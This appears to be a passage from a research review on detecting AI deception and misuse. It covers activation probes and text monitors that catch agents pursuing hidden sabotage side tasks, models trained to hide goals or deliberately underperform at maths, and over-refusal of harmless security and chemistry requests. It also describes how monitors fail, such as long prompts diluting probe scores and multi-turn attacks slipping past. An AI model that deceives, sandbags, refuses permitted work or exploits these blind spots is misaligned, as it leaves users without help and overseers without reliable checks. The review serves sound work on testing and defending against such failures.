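Two months later, FAR.AI reported much better transfer in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). The training set, Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. About three-quarters come from existing datasets to which the researchers added a follow-up question, such as whether the assistant had answered accurately, and a true or false reply. Another 18% contain replies that various models generated in deception games, under pressure or in disreputable roles. The rest cover special cases such as misreporting a tool's result.

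Most of these statements contradict something earlier in the same transcript, so the label does not depend on which model wrote the text. The researchers could therefore use the same examples for every model they probed, but this made nearly all of the training data off-policy. They acknowledge that the dataset is largely artificial.

They trained four kinds of probe. Two read a single token at several layers and average the results. The other two, called EFC and axial, combine information from many tokens and six layers at once. To score a model's reply or action, the researchers append a question and supply both possible answers in turn. For a question where "no" would be the lie, the score is:

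contrast score = probe score after "No" − probe score after "Yes"

Taking the difference removes anything in the context that raises both scores equally.

In the main tests, an AI agent does a job for a user in a simulated environment. In some runs, the researchers also instruct the agent to complete a hidden side task. SHADE-Arena supplied 14 scenarios and 700 runs per agent, and BashArena supplied 628 tasks and 3,140 runs. A language model labelled the steps that served the side task. Every step from the first labelled one onwards counts as positive, while earlier steps and all steps in the honest runs count as negative. The text monitors used for comparison read the agent's actions but not its reasoning or system prompt.

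| Test | Best probe, AUROC | Best action-only text monitor, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena | 0.980 | 0.976 |

Probes and text monitors differ little in AUROC, but probes have a larger advantage in recall at a low false positive rate. On the agent Qwen3.5-397B, the EFC probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the positive steps than a text monitor based on Kimi K3, another large model, at a false positive rate of 1%. Probes also cost far less to run. Text monitors using Anthropic and OpenAI models did worse than the best open-weight ones because the providers blocked some requests, so the results do not show how well those models could have done.

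Hollinsworth and colleagues set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate using the test's own negative steps, which a developer could not do in advance for a new setting. Even at that rate, if errors were independent, 63% of honest runs with 100 steps would trigger at least one false alarm. Errors within a run are probably correlated, which would lower that share, but the researchers say that false positives may still be a problem in deployment.

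The probes may have benefited from the instruction to carry out a side task. An agent's activations depend on all the text it has processed, including that instruction, while the text monitors were not given the system prompt. Counting earlier steps in the same runs as negatives partly controls for this, because a probe that detected only the instruction would flag those steps too. But such a probe could still separate instructed runs from honest ones without detecting any harmful action. This cue would be absent when misbehaviour arises without an instruction.

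The researchers also asked different follow-up questions in the two environments. On SHADE-Arena they asked whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. On BashArena that question produced too many false alarms in long runs, so they asked whether the agent had taken actions towards a hidden side task, which describes the planted misbehaviour almost exactly. Compared with the more general question, this raised AUROC on BashArena by 0.03–0.06 for Qwen3.5-397B and by up to 0.12 for Kimi K3. The EFC and axial probes on Kimi K3 scored at least 0.97 with every question, so the wording does not explain their success. But a developer who doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect may have to ask a broader question, and would probably see lower scores with some models.

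### Lies that the text does not reveal

A text monitor can often detect when an agent is doing something the user did not request, so Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that cannot be identified from the transcript alone. In one test, they asked a model a multiple-choice question ten times and kept the question only if the answer never changed. They then added a hint pointing to a different answer and checked whether the probes could detect when the model had gone against its earlier belief. The axial probe was close to perfect on Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, but so was comparing the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying outside help.

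Another test used falsehoods that models developed in China produced about politically sensitive subjects. All four probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The test included only answers that a judge had rated almost certainly deceptive or almost certainly truthful, so it left out the harder cases.

The researchers also tested eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of them. It was lower for two models that hide a belief about the user's gender (0.81 and 0.83) and lowest for one that deliberately does badly at maths (0.63). When the researchers put an example of the maths behaviour in the conversation, that model's AUROC rose to 0.93. They suspect that the model lacks information about its own behaviour without the example.

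The remaining model recommends a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers and denies doing so. The probe detected the denial with an AUROC of 0.997 when the prompt described the user as an enterprise customer. When the prompt described a free customer, for whom the model behaves normally, the AUROC was 0.75 and the probe caught only 2% of the denials at a false positive rate of 2%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may "believe" its denial in that case. If so, a developer who tested only free-customer prompts would miss the hidden goal, even with a detector that works well.

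### Why the August and October results differ

The two studies differ in almost every respect, so their scores are not a direct comparison of methods:

| | Hopkins and colleagues | Hollinsworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a positive | Mostly a contradiction of a belief stated elsewhere | In training, a contradiction of the context; in the main tests, steps from the start of a side task |
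| Training examples | About 5,000 per run | Up to 152,980 |
| Detector | Fine-tuned language model | Probe on an unchanged model's activations |
| Models | Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters | Nine models, from 2 billion parameters upwards |
| Main test | Lie types absent from training | Simulated agents with instructed side tasks |
| AUROC on that test | 0.70–0.75 | Up to 0.987 |

Label quality is an obvious candidate. If a share e of the labels in a balanced test is wrong at random, the AUROC that researchers measure is:

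measured AUROC = (1 − 2e) × true AUROC + e

Random label errors could explain the gap between familiar types and those left out of training only if the errors were concentrated in the left-out types. With 25% of labels wrong, even a perfect detector would score only 0.75, which is close to what Hopkins and colleagues found. But they had already corrected the labels that GPT-5 rejected, and their detectors reached 0.95 on familiar types. By the same formula, a score of 0.95 would be impossible if more than 5% of the labels for those types were randomly wrong.

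Systematic errors are a more plausible explanation. If the label for one type actually records agreement with the user, a detector can learn to recognise agreement, score well on that type and fail on all the others. FIBS avoids much of this problem by focusing on contradictions within a transcript. Its estimated label error is only 0.74%, although that estimate comes from comparing its labels with another language model's judgments. The narrower definition probably helped, but it excludes some of the cases that Hopkins and colleagues found hardest.

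The amount of training data also seems to matter. Hollinsworth and colleagues varied the number of transcripts from about 3,000 to 152,980, and performance on SHADE-Arena was still improving at the largest size. Every training set drew equally on all 28 families, so this result shows the benefit of more examples at a fixed level of variety. Hopkins and colleagues instead added more types of lie and found no benefit, though they used far fewer types and examples. The two findings are compatible, but neither experiment shows how many families a detector needs, or whether FIBS would work as well with half its families and the same number of transcripts.

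Access to internal states alone does not explain the difference. Natarajan and colleagues, Kumar, and Cooney and colleagues tested probes that also read activations, and these transferred poorly. EleutherAI's linear probes also transferred poorly in the July contest, and all five that it examined afterwards scored significantly below chance on at least one new dataset. Its best entry without access to internal states had an average AUROC of 0.926, and adding internal signals raised this only to 0.945.

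EleutherAI also found that a text judge can succeed without detecting signs of dishonesty in the suspect's replies. It built a test of 120 trivia questions in which the suspect model always gave the same reply, that it did not know the answer. The model could answer half of the questions, so half of the replies were false. Three judges still reached AUROCs of 0.66–0.76, apparently because different language models can often answer the same questions. Judges that see only text can therefore score high more easily on lies about common knowledge than on lies about a model's private aims.

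More elaborate probes account for some of the improvement, but not on every model. On Kimi K3, the probes that combine many tokens scored 0.98 on SHADE-Arena, compared with 0.89 for the linear probes. On the other large models, all four designs scored within 0.05 of each other.

Model size may explain more. Hopkins and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than the ones they fine-tuned, could identify lies with an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 when simply asked. In the FIBS tests, every probe did far worse on the smallest model of each family. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 models and found that all four of their detectors worked better on more capable ones, though only for prompted lies. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the probes trained on FIBS also did well on most of the hidden-goal models, which are the same size as the largest Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters). But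 those models are newer and may be more capable at the same size.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from seven models that Hollinsworth and colleagues took from Cooney and colleagues. On trained lies, Cooney and colleagues' best probes had a median AUROC of 0.75. The axial probe trained on FIBS had a median of 0.908 across those seven models and the cloud-provider model. But a baseline with no FIBS training, which only compares how likely the model is to admit or deny that it answered truthfully, had a median of 0.913. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only lies that a monitor could detect in the model's reasoning and honest denials that the same monitor did not flag. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from how they selected cases and questioned the model, rather than from the larger training set.

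## Do misuse classifiers hold up on production traffic?

A misuse classifier flags requests for help with something harmful, such as a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. Its developers can run it on real conversations and count how many it flags, which gives them an advantage over people who build lie detectors. Harmful requests are so rare that the share of conversations flagged is a tight upper bound on the false positive rate. Missed attacks are much harder to count, so developers still estimate recall on attacks written or generated for testing.

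### How Google DeepMind tested its Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues tested their cyberattack probes on nine kinds of data, some of which they deliberately left out of training:

| Data | Training | Threshold choice | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short harmless questions about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless multi-turn conversations about security | Yes | No | Yes |
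| Long ordinary prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long attacks | No | No | Yes |
| Disguised attacks (two sets) | No | No | Yes |

The short ordinary prompts include real traffic with personal information removed. The training traffic came from one Google product, and the traffic used to choose the threshold and run the test came from another. The researchers chose the threshold using only non-coding prompts and tested using only coding prompts. Security experts curated the short attacks and the short harmless security questions, but the multi-turn conversations are synthetic.

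The researchers chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. Raising the threshold therefore lowers this error if it avoids one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts and adds fewer than ten points of missed attacks. The weights reflect how rare attacks are. They also rest on the assumption that people who ask about security will tolerate more false alarms than other users.

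The results depend heavily on the choice of weights. The paper also reports that, with a weight of 1 on missed attacks, the probe the researchers selected for further experiments flagged 0.2% of short ordinary prompts instead of 0.7%, but missed 17% of short attacks instead of 9%. Applying the stated weights to the published error rates does not reproduce the paper's overall test scores, so the individual error rates are a better guide.

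### The effect of input length

The short attacks have fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the long prompts are close to Gemini's limit of about a million. Several probes that worked on short attacks missed almost all of the long ones:

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
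| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest window (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax probe, 10 heads | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The first failure occurs because the probe averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each token of a 100-token harmful request scores +10, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags prompts with an average above 0. With 50 other tokens in the prompt, the average is (1,000 − 50) / 150, or about 6.3. With 899,900 other tokens, it is about −1, almost the same as for a prompt with no harmful request.

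An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but it still divides by the total weight of all tokens. If each harmful token has 100 times the weight of a harmless one, the average is about 9.9 for the short prompt and −0.9 for the long one, because the long prompt has so many harmless tokens that together they outweigh the harmful ones.

The selected probe instead takes an attention-weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. In the invented example, the highest-scoring window lies inside the harmful request and scores 10 in both prompts, however much text surrounds it. On the real test data, this change reduced the share of long attacks missed from 88% to 3%.

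Taking a maximum has a cost, because a longer input gives harmless text more chances to score high by accident. If each of m windows exceeds the threshold with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of a false alarm is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If a classifier has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly flagging each window, the chance of at least one false positive is 0.1% across 1,000 independent windows but 59% across 900,000. Overlapping windows are not independent, so the real increase would be smaller, but the chance would still rise with the number of windows.

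The MultiMax probes are especially prone to this problem. They apply several learned scoring rules, called heads, take the highest token score from each head, and add up the results. A single token's score varies more than an average over ten tokens, and each head's maximum tends to rise with prompt length, but the threshold was set on short prompts. With the smaller weight on missed attacks, the 20-head version flagged 23% of harmless long prompts instead of 82% and still missed fewer than 1% of the long attacks. But it missed 18% of the short attacks, twice as many as before, so a single threshold did not suit both lengths.

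Training directly on long prompts also worked. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.3% of long attacks, which shows that the original attention probe failed because of its training data, not because its design can't handle long inputs. However, training cost 22 times as much. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the accelerators' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. The windowed probe was nearly as accurate after training only on short prompts and conversations.

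Kramár and colleagues also searched for better probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The final design missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless prompts. These results are weaker evidence of transfer to long inputs because the search used some long prompts to judge candidate designs.

### How realistic the Gemini tests were

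The long prompts were also artificial. The researchers took short coding requests from real traffic, had Gemini recall public code repositories on related subjects, and added the code until the prompt was nearly as long as Gemini allows. To make long attacks, they placed a short harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository.

In these prompts the harmful part is a short, self-contained passage, which is the easiest case for a probe that relies on the highest-scoring window. A real user might ask a brief question whose harm depends on the attached code, so that no ten-token window looks harmful by itself. The tests also include no prompts between 10,000 tokens and the near-maximum lengths, a range that includes many real documents and code projects.

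The number of long attacks in the test is unclear. The paper gives 1,718 in one place and 436 in another, after prompts that overlapped with the training data were removed. Most of the published miss rates fit a set of 231 prompts, where a 3.0% miss rate would mean seven missed attacks. The rate for the probe trained on long prompts does not fit a set of that size, so the researchers may have tested it on a somewhat different set.

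Multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation starts innocently and becomes harmful, remained difficult to detect. The selected probe missed 26% of them and the mean linear probe missed 63%, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were such conversations. Adding more might help, though the study does not test this.

The findings informed Google's deployment of probes in Gemini, but the error rates above come from the test sets, not from the deployed probes.

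### Transfer to other sources

The best way to combine token scores depends on what the probe is meant to detect. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic conversations to detect high-stakes situations, which include requests for medical or financial advice as well as misuse. Probes that averaged the scores of all tokens, with or without weights, worked best on their outside datasets. Probes that used only the highest-scoring token or window did nearly as well on just one dataset, a set of medical dialogues. They suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on its whole context, whereas the long Gemini attacks depended on one passage.

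The probe's 43% recall at a 1% false positive rate is low, but the best language model tested reached only 55%. Neither would be adequate if every flag blocked a user. The probe is more useful as a first filter, because it catches far more of the high-stakes conversations at false positive rates of 20–40%, and a classifier that uses more compute can then check what it flags.

Adding 32 labelled examples from the target source to the synthetic training data also improved the probe's AUROC, and adding more took it past the best prompted model. The synthetic data remained useful even with 256 target examples. But half of the added examples were high-stakes. If one conversation in 10,000 contained an attack, a developer would need to randomly sample about 160,000 conversations to get 16 real attacks.

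In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tried to improve transfer without new training data. After the user's message, they added a short instruction asking the model to classify the input, then read the model's activations at the end of that instruction. They discarded the instruction before the model answered, so its reply to the user did not change. They ran leave-one-source-out tests with three models on 13 public datasets, which guards against some dataset shortcuts.

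The table shows averages over the nine datasets that contain malicious prompts. One instruction names the classes "malicious" and "benign", and the other calls them only "A" and "B". Recall is measured at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Model | AUROC, no instruction | AUROC, A/B | AUROC, malicious/benign | Recall, no instruction | Recall, A/B | Recall, malicious/benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
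| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 30% | 34% | 35% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 18% | 35% | 42% |

For Llama, the instruction with meaningless labels raised AUROC as much as the other instruction did, but it lowered recall from 31% to 22%. A developer comparing the two by AUROC would see almost no difference, even though one caught more than twice as many attacks as the other at a strict threshold.

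Recall also varied widely between datasets. With the malicious/benign instruction, the Llama probe caught 94% of the prompts in AdvBench but fewer than a third of the attacks in each of three other datasets. The Qwen probe caught only 0.5% of the attacks in the Mosscap dataset, even though its AUROC there was 0.90. David and Fomin caution that recall at a single strict threshold is noisy, and they rely more on the consistent direction of the change than on its size.

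The "wild" in the paper's subtitle refers to held-out public datasets, not production traffic. The negative examples are ordinary chat messages and instructions from public collections. All the inputs are chat-style, so the results may not carry over to long documents or agents that use software tools.

### Refusal rates on Claude's traffic

Anthropic has published the most direct measurements on real traffic. Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers mainly on synthetic examples. They also used a pool of harmless text, which came from contractors rather than production traffic. Their first prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and had deliberately strict thresholds. It refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so no product could use it.

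The researchers then greatly expanded the written list of permitted topics, generated more varied training data and reset the thresholds. The improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic when it covered the same range of weapons. A version limited to chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly sampled conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. The fall from 44% to 1.74% is the fairer comparison, because the 0.38-point figure also reflects a narrower range of topics.

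*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the successor. A probe monitors the model's activations during every exchange and sends suspicious exchanges to a fine-tuned language model, which evaluates the answer together with the question. The system then combines the two scores. From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, it ran in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring real traffic without acting on the results. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the language model, and the complete system would have refused 0.05%.

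They also measured earlier designs, all trained on synthetic data and covering the same range of weapons:

| Design | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output (older design) | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads input and output together | 0.038% |
| Small classifier followed by a larger one | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by a classifier (final design) | 0.050% |

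Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025. Most of that difference does not come from the new architecture, because their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. Thresholds, training data and the traffic itself may all have changed between the two measurements.

In these results, public conversations overestimated how often the classifiers would refuse private ones. The researchers set the thresholds of the first two designs in the table to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, the public collection that OpenAI also used to simulate deployment. On production traffic, the two designs refused 0.073% and 0.038%, so the WildChat rate was too high by factors of about 1.4 and 2.6. A service that attracts more chemists or security researchers might instead have a higher refusal rate than WildChat.

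The evidence on missed attacks comes from synthetic attacks and paid testers. Sharma and colleagues report that their chemical-weapons classifiers blocked more than 95% of synthetic attacks, compared with 14% for the model without them. For the later designs, Cunningham and colleagues paid people to try to get past the safeguards. The testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in about 695,000 attempts against the older design and one in about 198,000 against the final design. At the older design's rate, they would have found about 3.7 in 198,000 attempts. If attempts were independent, they would still find one or none about 12% of the time at that rate, so the difference is suggestive but not conclusive. People trying to evade a classifier adapt to it, so no fixed test set can establish how often they will succeed.

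### What a flag rate can show

The share of traffic that a classifier flags combines correct flags and false alarms:

share flagged = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

If a classifier flags 0.05% of traffic and harmful requests are rare, its false positive rate cannot be much above 0.05%, even if every flag is wrong. Developers can establish this limit without labeling any traffic, but they could not establish it with synthetic harmless prompts, because they would have to guess what millions of people ask.

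The share of traffic a classifier flags also reveals almost nothing about its recall. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, a classifier with perfect recall would flag only 0.001 percentage points more traffic than one that missed every attack and had the same false positive rate. Ordinary changes in what people ask about could hide that difference. Reading the flagged exchanges would show how many flags are correct, but finding missed attacks requires auditing traffic that the classifier did not flag.

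An overall rate also doesn't show which users receive the false alarms. The selected Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts, but 6.7% of short harmless security questions and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14% and 20% of the two security sets, respectively. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in false positives on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the fine-tuned classifiers did. A low average can therefore still mean frequent refusals for people whose legitimate work most resembles misuse. Developers can measure this on real traffic by calculating the rate separately for each subject.

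The same fault can give a classifier a low flag rate and make it miss attacks. The original Gemini attention probe flagged none of the 812 long harmless prompts in the test, the best result of any classifier in the study, but it also missed 88% of the long attacks. Averaging over so much text pulled the scores of both harmful and harmless prompts below the threshold.

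## How should a detector be tested out of distribution before it is used?

Google DeepMind tested its attention probe on prompts much longer than those in the training data and found that it missed 88% of long attacks. Other developers can plan tests the same way, starting with how real use will differ from training. A hypothetical lie detector illustrates the steps.

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that writes software and reports what it did to the user after each job. The company wants to flag false reports, such as a claim that every test passed when the agent had read a log showing a failure. It trains an activation probe on staged transcripts from six scenario families, including failed tests, skipped steps and deleted files. The false reports in the training data come from runs in which a system prompt told the agent to lie. All the figures for this detector are invented.

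### Listing the differences between test and use

The company begins by writing down how its transcripts differ from the agent's ordinary work, and how it could test each difference:

| Property | Staged transcripts | Real use | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the false report | Instruction to lie | No instruction | Scenarios with a motive but no instruction |
| Length | About 3,000 tokens | Up to 200,000 tokens | Longer versions of the same transcripts |
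| Setting | Simulated projects | Customers' projects | Sample of real runs |
| Agent | Current version | Later versions | Transcripts from the newest version |
| Language | English | Several | Translations |
| False reports | One in two | Perhaps one in 1,000 | Calculation from recall and false positive rate |

The company records any difference it cannot test as a gap. This list keeps it from mistaking an untested condition for a safe one, but only for conditions that someone thought of. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that more variety in training data does not guarantee that the data covers real conditions, because it is hard to anticipate which variations will occur.

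### Holding out whole sources

The company then runs a leave-one-source-out test on its six scenario families, so the probe cannot score well just by recognising a family's script. Recall is 94% on a random split of the transcripts but averages 71% on unseen families.

The agent is told to lie in all six families, so holding out one of them cannot show whether the probe depends on that instruction. The company therefore builds a seventh family, in which the agent has a reason to hide a failure but is not told to. The probe's recall on this family is 40%. If a single language model wrote all the scenarios, the company should also test the probe on held-out scenarios written by a different model. Holding out the most recent months of data shows whether the detector still works when the agent, its tools and its users change.

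Versions of one scenario, like transcripts of one incident, should all go in either the training set or the test set, and they do not count as independent cases. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that judge whether a model's written reasoning really produced its answer. They made 14,996 reasoning traces by varying 750 problems and treated the problems, not the traces, as the independent cases.

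Choosing the probe's layer or threshold also requires data. Once the company uses a held-out family for these choices, results on that family are no longer an independent test. The company therefore needs some families for development and others that it leaves untouched until the end. An outside body can enforce this by keeping the final test data secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes such a programme at NIST, the US standards agency. The programme will start with models that process images and text. Keeping the test data secret stops developers from tuning a system to it, but it can still share artefacts with the training data.

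### Fixing the threshold before the test

Before the final test, the company sets the threshold on development data so that the probe flags 1% of honest reports, and decides what recall it would accept. It then runs the test without changing either number. If it chose the threshold afterwards using the test's labels, the results would benefit from information that won't be available in use.

Suppose honest reports have an average score of 0 and false ones an average of 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of honest reports and catches 95% of false ones. If every score is 2 points lower on new transcripts, AUROC stays at 0.998, but recall falls from 95% to 37%. If every score is 1 point higher instead, the probe flags 9% of honest reports.

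After recording the results at the fixed threshold, the company can check AUROC to see whether the ranking has got worse or the scores have only shifted, which a new threshold could correct.

### Changing one factor, then all of them

To learn why recall falls, the company changes one property of its transcripts at a time and leaves the rest alone. It adds harmless log output to make them longer, for example, or deletes the instruction to lie but keeps the agent's report. The bug-detection tests followed the same principle when they replaced planted bugs with real ones before changing how common bugs were. The company then makes all the changes together:

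| Condition | Recall |
|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 94% |
| Longer | 86% |
| Translated | 89% |
| From a newer version of the agent | 90% |
| Instruction to lie removed | 72% |
| All four changes | 30% |

The separate losses of 8, 5, 4 and 22 points add up to 39, which would predict a recall of 55%, well above the 30% in the combined test. Separate tests can underestimate the combined loss because a detector may have several cues for the same case. Suppose each of two independent cues catches 70% of lies, so that together they catch 91%. Removing either cue lowers recall by 21 points, which suggests that removing both would lower it by 42. But with both gone, the detector catches lies only by accident.

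Testing each change separately helps identify causes, while testing them all together is closer to real use. The company can also leave one change at a time out of the full set, which shows how much each matters when the others are present. For k changes, the original test, the single-change tests, the full set and these leave-one-out tests make 2k + 2 conditions. That is 10 conditions for four changes and 22 for ten, compared with 16 and 1,024 for every combination.

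Some changes to a reasoning trace, such as to its wording or language, should not affect a detector's verdict. Mohammad and colleagues made pairs of traces that differed in such a way and counted how often the verdict changed. For a simple probe on a model's hidden states, the verdict changed in 29% of the reworded pairs but only 6% of the pairs in which the researchers had reordered independent reasoning steps.

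An out-of-distribution test requires retraining the detector with different random seeds, because verdicts on borderline cases may change even when the input does not. *SIFT* attributes over 80% of its detectors' instability to random seeds in its abstract, but its detailed results show this for only one of the six detectors. For the other five, the share is 27–30%, so changes to the input had a much larger effect than the choice of seed.

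The other control is a change that should alter the verdict, because a detector that gave every input the same verdict would pass every consistency check. The company can edit the log to show that all the tests passed and leave the agent's report unchanged. The report would then be true, so the probe should no longer flag it.

### Real harmless inputs and matched negatives

The company can estimate the probe's false positive rate on real data even though it has no confirmed lies. It runs the probe on 20,000 recent jobs, and the probe flags 600, or 3%. As with the misuse classifiers, this is close to the false positive rate if lies are rare. It is three times the rate on development data, so staged honest reports are easier to classify than real ones.

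The company still measures recall on staged lies, so a probe that detected only the staging might flag 95% of them and 0.1% of real jobs. The company would discover the problem only if it also tested the probe on staged honest reports, since the probe would flag most of those too. The company should therefore report all three rates.

It also needs matched negatives, which are honest cases that share the surface form of lies. Each kind tests a different explanation for a high score:

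| Matched negative | What a false alarm would suggest the probe detects |
|---|---|
| Agent has an instruction to lie but reports truthfully | The instruction |
| Agent honestly reports that a test failed | Words about failure |
| Agent repeats a tool's error that it had no reason to doubt | False statements, whether or not the agent knows they are false |
| Agent writes a fictional status report at the user's request | Invented content |
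| Agent truthfully denies deleting a file | Denials |

The instruction case is especially important for this detector because Kumar's probes scored failed lies as highly as successful ones. Matched negatives are deliberately difficult, so the share that a detector flags does not predict its false positive rate in ordinary use. But if the probe flags 35% of truthful reports written after an instruction to lie, the company knows that part of the probe's recall comes from detecting the instruction.

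### Simple baselines and the worst environment

A score is hard to interpret without knowing how well a simpler method does on the same cases. The company should try a classifier that only counts words. If that also scores highly, the test is too easy to show that the probe recognises dishonesty. The company should also give a language model the transcript and ask whether the report is true. The probe and the language model should get the same information, including the system prompt and the log. If they perform equally well, the probe may still be worth using because it costs less to run.

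*SIFT* shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Its new detector, also called SIFT, scored 0.72 on a measure that combines stability with sensitivity to real changes, while the best existing detector scored 0.67. But when Mohammad and colleagues trained four copies of the existing detector with different random seeds and averaged their outputs, the score rose to 0.71, which reduced the new detector's lead from 0.05 to 0.01.

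An average across environments can also hide a failure. Four of the detectors in *SIFT* had these AUROCs on familiar data and on three kinds of new data:

| Detector | Familiar data | New subject area | New model | New language | Average drop | Worst drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
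| Attribution-consistency | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| SIFT | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The attribution-consistency detector, which measures how stable a model's attention is from step to step, has a moderate average drop but does slightly worse than chance in the new language. Mohammad and colleagues report a gap of 0.16 for this detector, which is its average drop, while the gaps they report for the other five match those detectors' worst drops. Measured by its worst drop, it would have the largest gap of all six instead of the smallest among the existing detectors.

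Chance alone will make a detector look worse in some environments than in others. If its true recall were 70% in each of ten environments and a developer tested it on 100 lies from each, the lowest of the ten results would still be about 63% on average. A developer who plans to report the lowest result therefore needs enough examples from every environment and an uncertainty interval around each estimate.

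The imagined detector has its lowest recall (40%) on the family without an instruction to lie. That family also most resembles real use, so its recall is a better guide than the 71% average. The company might still use the detector to choose reports for human review, but it should not treat an unflagged report as verified.

### Can artificial stress tests stand in for natural shift?

Lengthening or translating a transcript is an artificial change, and a detector that works after such a change may still fail on changes that arise naturally. The best-known evidence for this comes from image classification. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Rohan Taori and colleagues tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions. These included synthetic changes, such as added noise, blur or tiny pixel changes designed to cause errors, and natural ones, such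 as newly collected photographs of the same categories.

More accurate classifiers tend to do better under every condition, so a high score on new photographs does not by itself show robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore measured how far each classifier exceeded expectations:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy expected from its score on ordinary data

Taori and colleagues measured a classifier's effective robustness, which is how far its accuracy on shifted data exceeds the accuracy expected from the trend among standard classifiers. Suppose standard classifiers with 75% accuracy on ordinary photographs usually reach 63% on newly collected ones. A classifier trained to withstand blur that also scores 75% and 63% has an effective robustness of zero, however well it handles blurred images. They found that robustness to synthetic changes led to little or no robustness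 to natural ones. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main approach that helped, but it left much of the accuracy gap in place.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021). They built test sets of natural changes, including paintings and other artistic versions of familiar objects, and photographs of shopfronts from different countries. They also introduced DeepAugment, which distorts training images in unusual ways by passing them through image-processing networks with altered internal settings. Training on these artificial images improved accuracy on the artistic versions, but not on some other changes, such as a change of country. No method they tested helped with every kind of change.

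The two results are compatible because artificial distortions can help when they affect the same features as the natural change, such as texture, but there is little reason to expect them to help with other changes. Later work supports Taori and colleagues' exception for varied training data. In 2022, Alex Fang and colleagues examined why the image-text model CLIP handled natural changes unusually well and attributed most of the gain to the diversity of its training images.

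Hofmeijer and colleagues cite several studies in which making synthetic training images more varied improved transfer to real images more than making them more realistic did. They also describe work in which simulated tests of object detectors reproduced many of the trends seen in real tests. That supports using simulation to find which conditions make a detector perform worse, but its error rates in simulation may still differ from those in real tests.

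This evidence concerns only images, so it may not apply directly to detectors that read text or activations. It still suggests giving more weight to a stress test when the change it simulates is known to occur in use. The simulated reposts in the deepfake tests copied the measured compression settings of real platforms, so a failure there is a serious warning. The imagined company knows that real transcripts are long, so it should also take the loss of recall on long transcripts seriously. It would learn much less about lies told without instruction from passing a paraphrase test.

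### When synthetic test data improves an estimate

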